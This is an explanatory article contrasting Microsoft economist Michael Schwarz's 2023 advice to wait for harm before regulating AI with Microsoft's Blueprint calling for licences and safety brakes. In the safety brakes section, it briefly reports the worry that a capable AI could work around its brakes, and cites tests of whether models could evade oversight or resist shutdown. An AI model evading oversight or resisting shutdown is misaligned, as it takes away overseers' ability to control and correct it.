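# Michael Schwarz's remarks on waiting for harm and Microsoft's calls for AI regulation in 2023

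## What did Michael Schwarz say about when to regulate AI?

On 3 May 2023 Michael Schwarz, Microsoft's chief economist, told a World Economic Forum panel that governments should not regulate artificial intelligence (AI) until it was causing some meaningful harm. In a policy paper published 22 days later, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (the Blueprint), Microsoft asked governments to create a new regulator to license the most capable AI models.

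### Schwarz's role at Microsoft

Schwarz is an economist who studies prices and markets. According to Microsoft's profile, *Michael Schwarz*, he earned a doctorate at Stanford's business school and began his career on Harvard's economics faculty. At Yahoo he headed the economics research unit and worked out how to set minimum prices in search advertising auctions. He then spent six years at Google, where he built a carpooling marketplace for the navigation app Waze and ended as chief economist of the cloud computing business.

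Schwarz's office at Microsoft has three main jobs. It forecasts demand so the company can plan its capacity and supply chain, advises on prices and discounts for products such as Windows and the Azure cloud service, and does market design, which means choosing a marketplace's rules so that buyers and sellers get good results.

Public policy is a small part of the office's work. The office handles some antitrust questions and helps Microsoft's sales organisation deal with governments, mostly as customers. Microsoft does not list AI legislation among the office's tasks. Schwarz (2025) described his job similarly in *Monday Evening Keynote*, a talk to a conference of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. He said he spent all his time on pricing, business models and similar questions until AI "hijacked" his life, and that his team has since put much of its effort into measuring AI's effect on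 productivity. Its studies of software engineers found gains ranging from low double digits to more than 50 percent.

Microsoft's official position on AI law came from its president, Brad Smith, who wrote the foreword to the Blueprint and cited the paper that September in his testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2023). But Schwarz appeared in Geneva under his Microsoft title and talked about what Microsoft was doing to make its products safe, so a listener had some reason to think he was speaking for the company.

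### The panel in Geneva

The World Economic Forum, which brings together political and business leaders, held its Growth Summit at its Geneva headquarters on 2 and 3 May 2023. The theme was jobs and opportunity (Chhabria, *Growth Summit 2023 Day 2*, 2023). Schwarz's session was about generative AI, which produces text or images on request. It opened the second morning at nine o'clock, according to the programme for the World Economic Forum's *Growth Hotspots* (2023). CNN anchor Zain Asher moderated. The Forum listed three other speakers: Nicole Sahin of Globalization Partners, Mihir Shukla of the software company Automation Anywhere, and Gevorg Mantashyan, Armenia's first deputy minister of high-tech industry.

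AI was already in the news that week. On the Monday, the *New York Times* had published an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google, said it was hard to see how to keep bad actors from misusing the technology. On the Thursday, US vice president Kamala Harris was due to meet the heads of Microsoft, Alphabet and OpenAI to discuss the risks. The Forum had also just released a jobs report. The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From The World Economic Forum’s Growth Summit* summarised its forecast as 83 million jobs lost and 69 million gained by 2027.

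### Two tests for regulation

The Sociable's *‘We shouldn’t regulate AI until we see meaningful harm’* (2023), published the following day, gives the fullest account of Schwarz's answer on regulation. He began by accepting the need for rules, saying "Clearly, we have to regulate it". He called his philosophy very simple, saying that rules should not throw out the baby with the bathwater and that lawmakers should not derive them from "abstract principles".

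"As an economist, I like efficiency," Schwarz said, and so "we shouldn't regulate AI until we see some meaningful harm that is actually happening". He contrasted such harm with "imaginary scenarios". This condition is the harm test. Schwarz was asking for what economists call "ex post" regulation, which follows harm, rather than "ex ante" regulation, which applies before any harm has occurred.

Asher asked Schwarz to confirm that he meant waiting for harm before regulating. "I would say yes," he replied, because nobody could predict where problems would appear, or whether they would. His case for waiting is therefore that legislators who act before a problem appears don't know what their rule is for and will probably target the wrong thing.

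Schwarz used the driver's licence as his example. He said that governments first required licences after "many dozens of people" had died in car accidents, and that they were right to wait. If they had required licences when there were two cars on the road, he said, they "would have completely screwed up that regulation". Whether or not the history is accurate, the example illustrates his point that lawmakers needed to learn from early accidents what a licence had to test.

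Schwarz gave more than one answer about how much harm should come before regulation. He said there had to be "at least a little bit of harm" and asked whether anybody had yet lost as much as a thousand dollars. On a planet of eight billion people, he said, a smaller loss was obviously no reason to regulate. But his licence example implies a threshold of dozens of deaths. A single successful fraud carried out with a chatbot could meet the $1,000 threshold, so the wait would be short, whereas waiting for dozens of deaths could take years. A legislator cannot tell from the word "meaningful" which threshold he had in mind.

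Schwarz said that once the harm test is met, lawmakers must also apply a cost-benefit test, asking whether the harm a rule would prevent outweighs the benefits it would block. He gave the extreme example of a rule that prevents $1,000 of harm but also prevents $1 million of benefit, leaving the world $999,000 worse off. In *AI ‘will cause real damage,’ Microsoft chief economist warns*, Bryce Baschuk of Bloomberg News quoted him as saying that the benefits of regulation to society "should be greater than the cost to our society".

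Few economists would dispute that principle. The harm test is contentious, and it does not follow from the cost-benefit test, because an analyst can weigh costs and benefits before any harm occurs by multiplying the size of a possible harm by its probability. Suppose a rule would block $1 million of benefit and prevent a 1% chance of a $1 billion harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so the rule passes the cost-benefit test in advance, but under the harm test regulators would have to wait until the harm had begun. Anyone who holds both tests, as Schwarz did, has to believe that forecasts about AI are too poor to use in the calculation at all.

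He also said that policymakers should not directly regulate training sets, the collections of data from which AI models learn. Baschuk quotes him as saying that doing so would be "pretty disastrous" and that if Congress were to make such decisions, "good luck to us".

Others on the panel did not accept the case for waiting. The Innovator reported that they worried about companies releasing the technology without proper guardrails. Shukla pointed to social media, which had brought election interference, fake news and polarisation, and asked who would have thought a like button could cause all that. His example supports Schwarz's premise, since hardly anyone foresaw what the button would do. But it also shows the danger of Schwarz's conclusion, because the damage had spread through whole societies by the time it was plain. The Innovator misspells Schwarz's name and dates the summit a day early,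 so its details need some care, but its editor moderated other sessions at the summit.

### His warnings of damage

Schwarz asked for patience even though he expected AI to cause harm. In the same session he said he was "quite confident" that bad actors would use it and that "it will cause real damage". He named spammers and people who want to manipulate elections, and he worried about them far more than about unemployment. He called those who fear for their jobs "paranoid". He argued that malicious users could do a great deal of damage long before AI could take everyone's work, since "breaking is much easier than building".

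Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft's chief economist is convinced that A.I. will be 'used by bad actors'*, a report for Fortune, quotes Schwarz's hope that AI would never become as deadly as the internal combustion engine. She also compares him with Hinton, who shared his fear of misuse but disagreed with him about employment. Hinton thought AI might take away more than drudgery.

These forecasts conflict with Schwarz's reason for the harm test, which was that nobody can predict the problems, since he confidently predicted two of them. The statements can be reconciled if being sure that spammers will use a new tool is different from knowing which products they will use, whom they will hurt or what rule would stop them. A legislator needs to know those details. The published quotations do not show Schwarz drawing this distinction, but his "clearly" and "until" do show that he expected the harm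 test to be met and a rule to be written afterward to fit the damage.

Schwarz was generally optimistic about AI. Whiting (2023) opened *Growth Summit 2023*, her write-up for the Forum, with his remark, "If we play it right, we'll all be better off." He also expected the change to be slow. He thought AI, like every earlier technology, would change nothing in the short run and everything in the long run. Someone who expects large benefits and gradual change will naturally worry more about a mistaken early rule than about delay.

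### How the first reports differed

Press reports of the session gave rather different impressions of Schwarz. Bloomberg published its story about an hour after the scheduled end and led with the dangers of AI. The headline was Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Economist Warns Bad Actors Will Use AI to Cause Damage* (2023). Bloomberg reported the harm test in a single sentence in the third paragraph: AI "clearly" needed regulation, but lawmakers should wait until it caused "real harm".

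Other reports weakened Schwarz's advice to wait for harm. Prakash led with the comparison between AI and cars and added a statement from a Microsoft spokesperson. She quoted the cost-benefit test, including its opening words, "Once we see real harm", but left out the explicit advice to hold off until then. The Dow Jones report, which ran as Morningstar's *AI Could 'Cause Real Damage', says Microsoft's Chief Economist* (2023), described Schwarz as welcoming regulation and urging lawmakers to be careful. In Fox Business' *Microsoft executive warns AI will cause 'real damage' in the wrong hands*, a rewrite of the Bloomberg story, he called for regulation but wanted lawmakers to wait for a clear threat. A threat comes before the harm, so a government following that version could still regulate in advance, which Schwarz had told Asher it should not do.

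The Sociable emphasized Schwarz's opposition to early regulation in both its headline and its closing comment on him, though it also included his statement "Clearly, we have to regulate it" and his warnings about bad actors. In the Forum's own coverage, by contrast, Whiting quoted Schwarz on productivity and did not mention the harm test, while Chhabria's summary of the summit's AI discussion said that regulation of the technology's development and deployment "will be vital".

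Much of the record depends on The Sociable, so its article needs careful handling. Tim Hinchliffe, the site's editor, wrote it. He says his coverage includes policies proposed by "unelected globalists", a phrase hostile to bodies such as the Forum, and his headline fits that outlook. The quotations are more reliable. Bloomberg has the same "clearly" and nearly the same words for the cost-benefit question, Fortune has a matching sentence about being "quite confident", and The Innovator confirms in paraphrase that Schwarz preferred to see a problem before intervening. The Sociable's quotations also contain grammatical slips that an editor tidying or inventing them would probably have removed.

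The other early reports do not include the exact wording of the harm test, the exchange with Asher, the driver's licence, or the figures of $1,000 and $1 million. The World Economic Forum posted a recording of the session, just over fifty minutes long, without a transcript. Schwarz's advice to wait is therefore well attested, but the exact phrases that made it famous depend on one unfriendly reporter's transcription.

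## What did Microsoft officially ask governments to do in 2023?

Before Schwarz spoke in Geneva, Microsoft had called for AI laws only in general terms. It published its proposal to license AI afterward, on 25 May 2023.

### From general rules to licences

In the 1990s, when Microsoft was in trouble with regulators, Smith argued that regulation kills innovation. Michigan Public (2019) reported that he had come to think the company got many things wrong in those years, and that he wanted technology firms to work with governments to protect democracy. Microsoft's timeline of its own AI work also lists an early call for regulation of facial recognition.

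Smith discussed generative AI in Microsoft's *Meeting the AI moment* (2 February 2023). He wrote that technologies like AI needed "new rules of the road" because some organisations would never adopt responsible practices voluntarily. He wanted the law to focus on the riskiest applications. He did not propose licences or a new agency.

Smith went a little further in March, when Lesley Stahl interviewed him on *60 Minutes*. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had recently made threats in a conversation with a journalist, and Stahl asked what would restrain less responsible companies. According to the CBS News transcript, *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, Smith replied that laws were the only way to avoid "a race to the bottom". When Stahl asked whether he would support an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration for technology, he said, "I think I probably would", and suggested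 "something like a digital regulatory commission".

Two days before the Geneva panel, the head of Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI described the company's internal safeguards in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). Nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. The post contained no request for legislation.

When Schwarz advised governments to wait for harm, Microsoft's public position was that AI needed new laws, and its president was inclined to accept a regulator. The company had no published licensing policy at the time, so Schwarz's advice did not contradict one.

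Smith repeated the general point on 9 May, six days after the panel. "Inevitably we will need new laws and new regulations," he told a Washington think tank, according to The Washington Times (2023). He did not say what the laws should contain.

The specific proposal came from OpenAI, the ChatGPT maker in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. On 16 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that there should be a US or global agency for AI, as The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported. He also called for licences for the most capable models. Nine days later, in the Blueprint, Smith's *Governing AI* (2023), Microsoft endorsed his call for licences and asked for a new regulator to run the licensing. Smith wrote that Altman had testified "last week", so he finished the text after the hearing, though the company may have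 begun drafting its proposals earlier.

Other large companies disagreed about the agency. Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft*, a Fortune report, noted that Google wanted existing regulators to supervise AI in their own sectors. According to CNN (2023), IBM made a similar case in an op-ed on the day the Blueprint launched, arguing that existing agencies best understood the industries they oversaw.

Three days after the launch, Smith said in a television interview that countries would bring in rules within the year, and he urged the United States to keep pace with Japan and others (Redmond Magazine, *Microsoft's Smith Expects Generative AI Regulation Soon*, 2023).

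### The five points

Microsoft asked governments to:

1. build on existing safety frameworks, above all the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had completed four months earlier;
2. require safety brakes for AI systems that control critical infrastructure;
3. create a legal framework that follows the technical structure of AI, with licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them;
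4. promote transparency and give academics and nonprofits access to AI computing;
5. form partnerships with companies to use AI against the social problems that come with it.

The first point relied mostly on government purchasing. Microsoft suggested a presidential order requiring companies that sell "critical decision systems" to the US government to attest that they follow the NIST framework. These systems affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. Under the fourth point, Microsoft supported labels on some AI-generated content and a public registry of high-risk systems. It also promised an annual report on its own practices.

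The second and third points would have restricted companies far more, because a firm would have needed the right licence to run certain systems lawfully.

### Safety brakes

The term comes from elevators. In 1854 the inventor Elisha Otis cut his elevator's cable in front of a New York crowd to show that its brake would stop its fall. Smith argued that people should have a similar way to stop an AI system that runs a power grid, a water supply or a city's traffic lights. He asked governments to take four steps.

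First, governments would define which systems needed brakes. A power company's customer service chatbot, for example, would not need them. As a starting point for the definition, Microsoft suggested systems that affect large networks, handle physical inputs and outputs, act at least partly on their own and could cause large-scale harm.

Governments would then require developers to design brakes into those systems. The details would vary, but every system would have to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or shut down if it behaved in unintended ways.

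The third step would require operators, such as the power company, to test the system in the setting where they planned to use it and monitor it afterward. Microsoft wanted it to be "provable" that people could stay in control at all times. That is a demanding standard because, as Smith acknowledged elsewhere in the Blueprint, developers could not fully predict what the most capable models would do.

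Finally, these systems could run only in licensed data centres. The operator would have its own way to intervene if the first brake failed. A power company could build a data centre and apply for a licence itself instead of renting space from Microsoft or a competitor.

Smith raised the objection that an AI system more capable than people might work around its brakes. He replied that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found them not capable enough to evade human oversight or resist being shut down. That answer covered only the models of early 2023, and Smith relied on the licensing regime for later ones.

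### Three layers of rules

For its third point, Microsoft divided AI into layers and wanted different rules for each. A person uses an application such as ChatGPT, the application draws on a model such as GPT-4, and the model runs on computers in a data centre.

Microsoft thought existing law was mostly enough for AI applications. US law, for example, already forbids banks to discriminate by race or gender when granting mortgages, whether or not they use AI to make the decision. Microsoft wanted regulators to have the expertise to oversee such uses. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, would need specialists who could judge a company's use of AI in a drug trial.

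Among AI models, Microsoft wanted new laws only for the few highly capable ones at the frontier. These models' abilities had sometimes surprised their developers, who discovered some of them only after a limited release to users. Smith praised the developers' safety standards but did not think society should depend on their self-restraint. "We need regulatory frameworks that anticipate and get ahead of the risks," he wrote.

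Data centres would need licences too. To get one, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly comply with export controls. Microsoft's reason was that inspectors can find the buildings where frontier models are trained much more easily than they can track finished models. Training takes a huge amount of specialised equipment, and OpenAI had developed GPT-4 in a Microsoft facility in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips. But anyone with access to a finished model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can easily copy them to another country.

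This form of control works only as long as training needs big data centres. Kahn pointed out that a start-up called Together had proposed training large models on networks of idle computers, including people's laptops, which would bypass the licensed facilities.

### How a model licence would work

A regulator would first have to decide which models needed a licence. Microsoft suggested starting with a threshold based on computing power, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but it is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. If researchers find a method that halves the calculation needed, a developer can build an equally capable model that falls below the threshold.

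Microsoft therefore wanted to replace this threshold "in short order" with one based on capabilities that matter for safety and security. It did not propose a figure for the first threshold or a list of capabilities for the second. It offered to share its technical knowledge with governments so they could work these out.

A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator before starting a large training run. The developer would assess the model's risks, looking especially for dangerous or unexpected abilities, and have its own staff and outside experts test the model before release. How widely it could release the model would depend on the remaining risk and on how well users and regulators could manage that risk. After release, the developer would keep monitoring the model to check that its safeguards worked and that people remained in control.

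In his launch speech in Washington, also called *Governing AI*, Smith added that licence holders should tell the government about problems that arise. He also wanted the agency to issue licences quickly so as not to slow innovation.

Microsoft did not make clear whether a developer would need permission before training a model or only before releasing it. The Blueprint's text refers to a licence "to develop or deploy" a highly capable model, but its chart applies the model licence to deployment and puts training under the data centre's licence. The difference matters because a company could do harm with a model it never released, or the model could be stolen. Advance notice of a training run would not by itself give the regulator the power to refuse permission.

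### Know your customer

To enforce all this, Microsoft borrowed the idea of "know your customer" rules from banking. These rules require banks to verify their customers' identities, assess the risk each one poses and watch transactions for signs of money laundering or other crime. Smith expanded the idea to "KY3C", for cloud, customer and content.

A developer would have to use a licensed data centre. For sensitive uses, the company that dealt directly with a customer would have to know who that customer was. Video and audio produced by AI should be labelled so that the public could identify it.

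Data centre operators would also help the regulator check that developers had licences. Microsoft suggested that operators could report any computing use large enough to indicate a major training run, which might expose an unlicensed project. It left open who would collect and keep the customer data.

Kahn observed that open-source developers would struggle to comply because anyone can download their models and use them for almost anything. This was one reason critics said licensing would favour large firms.

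### What Smith told Europe

On 29 June Smith presented the five points in Brussels, where the European Union was negotiating the final text of its AI Act. He based his speech on the chapter *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023), in which he supported the act's main approach of stricter rules for riskier systems. He said Microsoft would test all its AI systems before release without waiting for the act to take effect.

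In Brussels, Smith asked for less licensing than he had in Washington. The Blueprint's summary of the model layer calls for "new regulations and licensing", but the matching sentence in the Brussels text mentions only "new regulations". He instead included model licences in a proposed voluntary code for the G7 group of large democracies. Countries that signed the code would agree to write its contents into their national systems. He still wanted AI that controlled critical infrastructure to run only in licensed data centres.

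He suggested that suppliers of high-risk systems to European authorities could have to pass independent audits, a stricter approach than his US proposal that suppliers vouch for themselves. He also wanted countries to recognise one another's safety approvals for AI, as they do for aircraft.

### The September testimony

By September, Smith had a specific plan from US lawmakers to respond to. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had just announced a framework for AI legislation. It was only an outline, but Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Under the framework, an independent oversight body would run a licensing regime. Companies would have to register with this body if they developed sophisticated models or models for high-risk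 situations, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). The senators also wanted to let private individuals sue.

Smith testified on 12 September before the two senators' subcommittee, which had heard Altman in May. In his written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), he called their framework "a strong and positive step" and said that Microsoft supported its licensing regime. The senators' plan was broader than the Blueprint because it also covered models that were not at the frontier but had high-risk uses. Smith praised the plan for addressing both models and uses, but his own licensing proposal again covered only highly capable models. He said that most other models needed no new legislation.

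Much of the testimony repeated the Blueprint, including the four steps for safety brakes and the three layers. Smith added that Congress should replace Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, with rules better suited to AI. He put more emphasis on deployers, the organisations that put AI systems to use, and said they should have to prove they could operate the safety brakes developers had built. He also warned that Congress needed to consider how licensing would affect open-source models, a problem he had not discussed when he set out the licensing plan in May.

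Smith became more tentative on some details. In May he had written that developers "will need" to control the release of models according to risk, but in September he said only that a licensing regime might require this. He was firmer about the need for legislation. Microsoft and other companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July. Smith told the senators that these were a good foundation but that laws had to build on them, because the risks were too important, and their scale "too unknowable", for companies to regulate themselves.

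Smith acknowledged that few AI systems yet controlled critical infrastructure in a way that would call for safety brakes. "But we shouldn't use that as an excuse for delay," he said, and he urged Congress to put safeguards in place "ahead of time".

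## Do the two positions contradict each other?

The two positions contradict each other on timing. Schwarz wanted governments to wait to regulate AI until it caused meaningful harm, while Microsoft wanted them to license highly capable models before such harm occurred. But the conflict covers only part of AI, because Microsoft left most uses to existing law.

### Timing

Schwarz opposed rules for "imaginary scenarios". Smith wanted frameworks that "anticipate and get ahead of the risks", including risks that had not yet caused harm. Outside testers found that GPT-4 and Claude could not evade human oversight, which under Schwarz's harm test is a reason to hold off on regulation. Smith cited the same finding, then argued that governments needed to act on frontier models to "get ahead of the future". In September he praised the Blumenthal-Hawley licensing plan for its "urgency and speed".

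Schwarz and Smith also drew different lessons from the difficulty of prediction. Schwarz gave it as his reason for waiting. Smith, like Shukla on the Geneva panel, pointed to social media. He recalled that commentators had praised it for spreading democracy during the Arab Spring, and that five years later it had become a weapon against democracy. He concluded that people should "think early on" about what could go wrong with AI.

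The Blueprint's better answer to Schwarz is the kind of rules it proposed. Lawmakers who ban a product or restrict training data need to know in advance what the harm will be. They need to know less if they require a developer to announce large training runs, test its model and monitor it after release, because those steps are meant to discover dangers. Somebody still has to decide which test results should stop a release, and Microsoft left that to later work.

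Schwarz and Smith both thought companies should be careful before harm occurred, but they disagreed about whether the state should also act before then. Schwarz told the panel that "we have to be very careful and very vigilant", as The Sociable reported. Microsoft's internal standard requires its engineers to look for potential harms ahead of time. The company turned down a California police department that wanted to use real-time facial recognition on body and dashboard cameras. Smith called that use premature, and reviewing the case helped persuade Microsoft that facial recognition needed new laws.

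### Scope

Schwarz applied the harm test to AI in general, without separating a chatbot from a system that runs a power grid. Smith distinguished between such uses and wrote that "in many areas, we don't need new laws". He thought most uses of AI posed no significant risk, and he did not want to regulate the "rich ecosystem" of models that already existed. For a company building an ordinary customer service chatbot in 2023, the two positions led to much the same result, because neither man asked for a new law to license it.

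Their reasons were different, though. Smith thought that existing law covered such uses, and joked that nobody could escape it by telling a judge that a machine "made me do it". Much of that law applies before harm occurs, so a government that relies on it is not necessarily waiting for harm. US drug companies, for instance, need approval from the Food and Drug Administration before they can sell a new medicine.

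AI's many uses are a problem for anyone who proposes a single rule. In Communications Daily's *Microsoft President Smith Wants AI Regulator* (2023), the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese objected to comparisons with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees one kind of installation. AI, he said, "gets used for so many different purposes", from driving cars to medical technology. He was arguing against a new AI agency, but his objection also weakens Schwarz's general advice to wait, because the right time to regulate AI that recommends music may be the wrong time for AI used in a water supply. Microsoft avoided part of the problem by proposing to license a few models and the data centres that run them, regardless of how customers used the models.

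The two positions therefore conflict directly over those licences, the safety brakes and a few smaller proposals, such as compulsory labels on some AI-generated video and audio. They are closest on the labels, because Smith wanted labels to deter people from using AI to deceive the public, and Schwarz had named election manipulation as one of the harms he expected.

### Weighing costs

Microsoft's legal proposals contain nothing like Schwarz's cost-benefit test. The closest passage is about the printing press. Smith wrote that Europe embraced the press while the Ottoman Empire mostly banned it, and that by 1500 people in the Netherlands read more books per head than anyone else. He connected this with the country's later economic success. The story illustrates the harm of banning a useful technology, which was also Schwarz's concern, but Smith used it to introduce his proposal for safety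 brakes. He argued that governments usually do best when they accept an invention and tame it.

Smith sorted systems by risk, both for the safety brakes and for the release of highly capable models, and did not compare costs and benefits. Sorting by risk keeps costs down by confining the strictest rules to a few systems, but it does not show that a particular rule is worth its cost. Smith did not estimate what a licence would cost or how much useful work it would delay, and he set no limit on what an operator should spend to prove that people could always stay in control.

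A licence could pass Schwarz's cost-benefit test, but Microsoft did not calculate whether it would. Smith has continued to describe the balance in general terms. In July 2026 he advised governments, "don't be heavy-handed, but have enough of a touch" (Fortune, 2026).

### Two driver's licences

Both men compared AI regulation with the driver's licence. Schwarz used the comparison in Geneva to argue that lawmakers should learn from accidents before regulating. Smith compared AI licensing with the regulation of cars and aircraft when he launched the Blueprint, according to Communications Daily. He returned to cars in September 2023, saying, "We have to prove that we can drive before we get a license."

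Schwarz's driving comparison was about when a government should create a licence, and Smith's was about what a driver must do to get one. A government could follow both by waiting for accidents, then passing a law that makes every new driver take a test before driving alone. But Smith wanted a licence for highly capable models before there had been any accidents to learn from.

American history supports Schwarz on the order of events. Massachusetts and Missouri passed the first state licence laws in 1903, when there were already far more than two cars on the road. The driving test usually came later still, as the federal table *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997) shows. These five states illustrate the range:

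| State | First licence law | First driver examination | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 1903 | 1952 | 49 |
| Massachusetts | 1903 | 1920 | 17 |
| New Jersey | 1906 | 1913 | 7 |
| Maryland | 1910 | 1910 | 0 |
| California | 1913 | 1927 | 14 |

The table does not count deaths, so it cannot confirm Schwarz's claim that "many dozens" of people had died before the first licences. It does show that Smith's version describes a later stage of the system, since for almost half a century Missouri drivers could get a licence without passing a state examination.

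The history of licence laws also weakens Schwarz's argument. He said that a licence law passed too early would have been badly wrong. The first laws were incomplete, but states improved them by adding examinations, so an imperfect early rule did not prevent a better one. Microsoft suggested a similar approach for AI, starting with a threshold based on computing power and replacing it later.

Waiting can also last much longer than it takes to learn from the harm. According to the Federal Highway Administration, all states have required driving licences only since 1954 and examinations only since 1959, more than fifty years after the first licence laws and long after it was clear that cars killed people.

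Smith's comparison also has a weakness. A driving examiner knows what a competent driver has to do because millions of people have driven and many have crashed. In 2023 nobody had comparable experience with highly capable models, and Microsoft had not yet listed the abilities a regulator should test for. On the other hand, lawmakers could learn gradually from car accidents because each one was small. If the first AI failure they learned from shut down a national power grid, the damage would be far greater.

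### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a danger has never caused harm but has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so a rule that costs $1 million a year can be worth passing before anyone has been hurt, depending on how well lawmakers target it.

If the rule prevents half the expected harm, it saves $5 million a year. It easily passes the cost-benefit test but fails the harm test.

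Now suppose that lawmakers have misunderstood the danger and the rule prevents only 5% of the harm. It saves $0.5 million a year, half of what it costs, and fails both tests. This is Schwarz's case for waiting. An accident might show lawmakers what they had misunderstood, and they could then write the better rule.

Lawmakers usually don't know which of the two rules they are writing. The good one gains $4 million a year after costs and the bad one loses $0.5 million, so passing the rule is worthwhile on average if it has more than a one-in-nine chance of being the good one. With these figures, Schwarz's case for waiting holds only if lawmakers are very unlikely to write the good rule. But the result depends heavily on the assumed 1% yearly chance of disaster. If that chance is 0.1%, even the good rule saves only $0.5 million a year, less than it costs, and should not pass. In 2023 there was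 no record of past AI disasters that could help lawmakers choose between those two probabilities.

The value of waiting also depends on which accident comes first. Lawmakers could learn from a minor one costing a few thousand dollars. If the $1 billion disaster comes first, they will learn too late to prevent it. At 1% a year, the chance of such a disaster within a decade is about 10%.

### When economists favour regulation in advance

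Economists have studied a closely related choice between safety regulation and liability, which lets people sue those who harm them. Liability applies after harm occurs, but it can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid one. Schwarz did not discuss liability in the published quotations, but it would be the main legal restraint on many AI companies while a government waited for his harm test to be met.

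Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published in a journal the following year, identified four conditions that decide which method works better. Regulation becomes more attractive when:

- the government knows more about the risk than the companies do;
- companies could not pay for all the harm they might cause;
- victims are unlikely to sue;
- regulation is cheap to administer compared with lawsuits.

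He concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while serious dangers to health or the environment call for regulation.

Shavell (1983) expressed the argument mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Suppose a company spends x on safety, p(x) is the resulting probability of an accident, and h is the harm an accident would do. The best level of spending for society minimises x + p(x) × h. But a company with assets of y cannot pay more than y, and there may be only a probability q that anyone will sue it. It will therefore minimise x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. If q is below 1, or the harm exceeds the company's assets, it will spend too little on safety.

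The invented figures from the worked example show how large this effect can be. At a 1% yearly risk of the $1 billion disaster, a start-up with $50 million in assets and a 50% chance of being sued afterward expects to pay $250,000 a year. A precaution that halved the risk would save the start-up $125,000, so it would not spend $1 million on it, even though the precaution would reduce society's expected losses by $5 million.

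Regulation has a different defect in Shavell's model. The regulator cannot see how much risk each company creates, so it sets the same standard for all of them. Even a careful regulator will then make low-risk companies spend too much on precautions and let high-risk ones spend too little. This is a more precise version of Schwarz's worry about badly aimed rules. Shavell found that combining regulation with lawsuits is usually best. The threat of lawsuits makes riskier companies do more than the minimum, and the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without them.

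Two of the four conditions gave Schwarz some support in 2023. AI developers knew far more about their models than governments did, and a licensing agency costs money every year, even if there are no accidents. The developers' knowledge supported his position less for highly capable models, because even the developers could not fully predict what those models would do.

The other two favoured Microsoft's proposals. A power grid failure could cost more than the company responsible could pay. Victims of AI fraud would often struggle to find the person who cheated them, and a manipulated election harms millions of people without giving any of them an obvious claim for damages. Shavell's analysis therefore supports regulation in advance for AI that could cause very large or untraceable harm. It gives much less support to new rules for ordinary products sold by companies that victims can identify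 and sue, but Microsoft was not asking for many rules of that kind.

### Has AI already met the harm test?

AI had already caused "meaningful harm", by one reading of the phrase, before Schwarz spoke. Smith cited an academic study that found speech-to-text systems made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. The finding led Microsoft to examine its own products and collect more varied speech data. People with hearing loss use this technology to follow conversations, so the errors were more than an imaginary scenario. However, they were not a financial loss like the $1,000 loss Schwarz gave as an example.

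Schwarz raised that figure in a rhetorical question and, in the published quotations, gave no evidence that everyone's losses had been smaller. Nobody could have settled this with official statistics, because the FBI did not report AI-related losses separately until its figures for 2025. The harm test therefore has a practical weakness, since a government may not know that harm has begun until somebody starts measuring it.

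By 2026, reported losses from AI-enabled scams far exceeded the $1,000 threshold. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reported that the FBI's first count listed 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, an average of about $40,000 per complaint. Criminals had used AI to clone voices and to make fake social media profiles and identity documents.

The total is only a rough measure of the harm AI caused. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the bureau said the total could be too low. Victims may not realise that a caller's voice is synthetic. But some of the criminals would have stolen the money without AI, and a cost-benefit test should count only the additional loss. Fraud figures also don't help determine whether harm has reached the higher threshold in Schwarz's licence example, which was dozens of deaths.

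Even with the $1,000 threshold met, it is unclear what regulation Schwarz's rule would now allow. He said that governments should not regulate "AI" until they saw harm, which suggests that any meaningful harm would permit regulating the whole field. But he also said they should wait "so that we see what is the real problem". By that reasoning, losses from cloned voices would justify rules against cloned voices, and perhaps the labels that Microsoft proposed, but not safety brakes for power grids, which would have to wait until AI had damaged one.

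## How did observers read the contrast, and has either side clarified it?

Neither Schwarz nor Microsoft appears to have explained how his advice to wait fits with the company's request for licences. The commentator who most directly accused Microsoft of contradicting itself compared Schwarz with its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and did not mention the Blueprint.

### Microsoft's response

On the day of the Geneva panel, a Microsoft spokesperson gave Fortune a statement, which Prakash included in her story. The company was optimistic that advances in AI would "solve many more challenges than they present", and believed that anyone who creates world-changing technology "must also ensure that the technology is used responsibly". The spokesperson did not endorse or correct the harm test, or mention regulation.

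The silence may mean little. Prakash's story left out Schwarz's explicit advice to hold off, so the spokesperson may not have been responding to it. Schwarz could also have agreed with the whole statement, since he too wanted companies to be careful.

Neither Schwarz nor Microsoft is known to have later corrected his remarks. The Blueprint came closest to a correction by taking the opposite view on timing for highly capable models, and Smith's September testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee still referred senators to it for details. Readers could therefore find out what Microsoft's policy was, but not whether the company thought its chief economist had been wrong or had simply been giving his own opinion.

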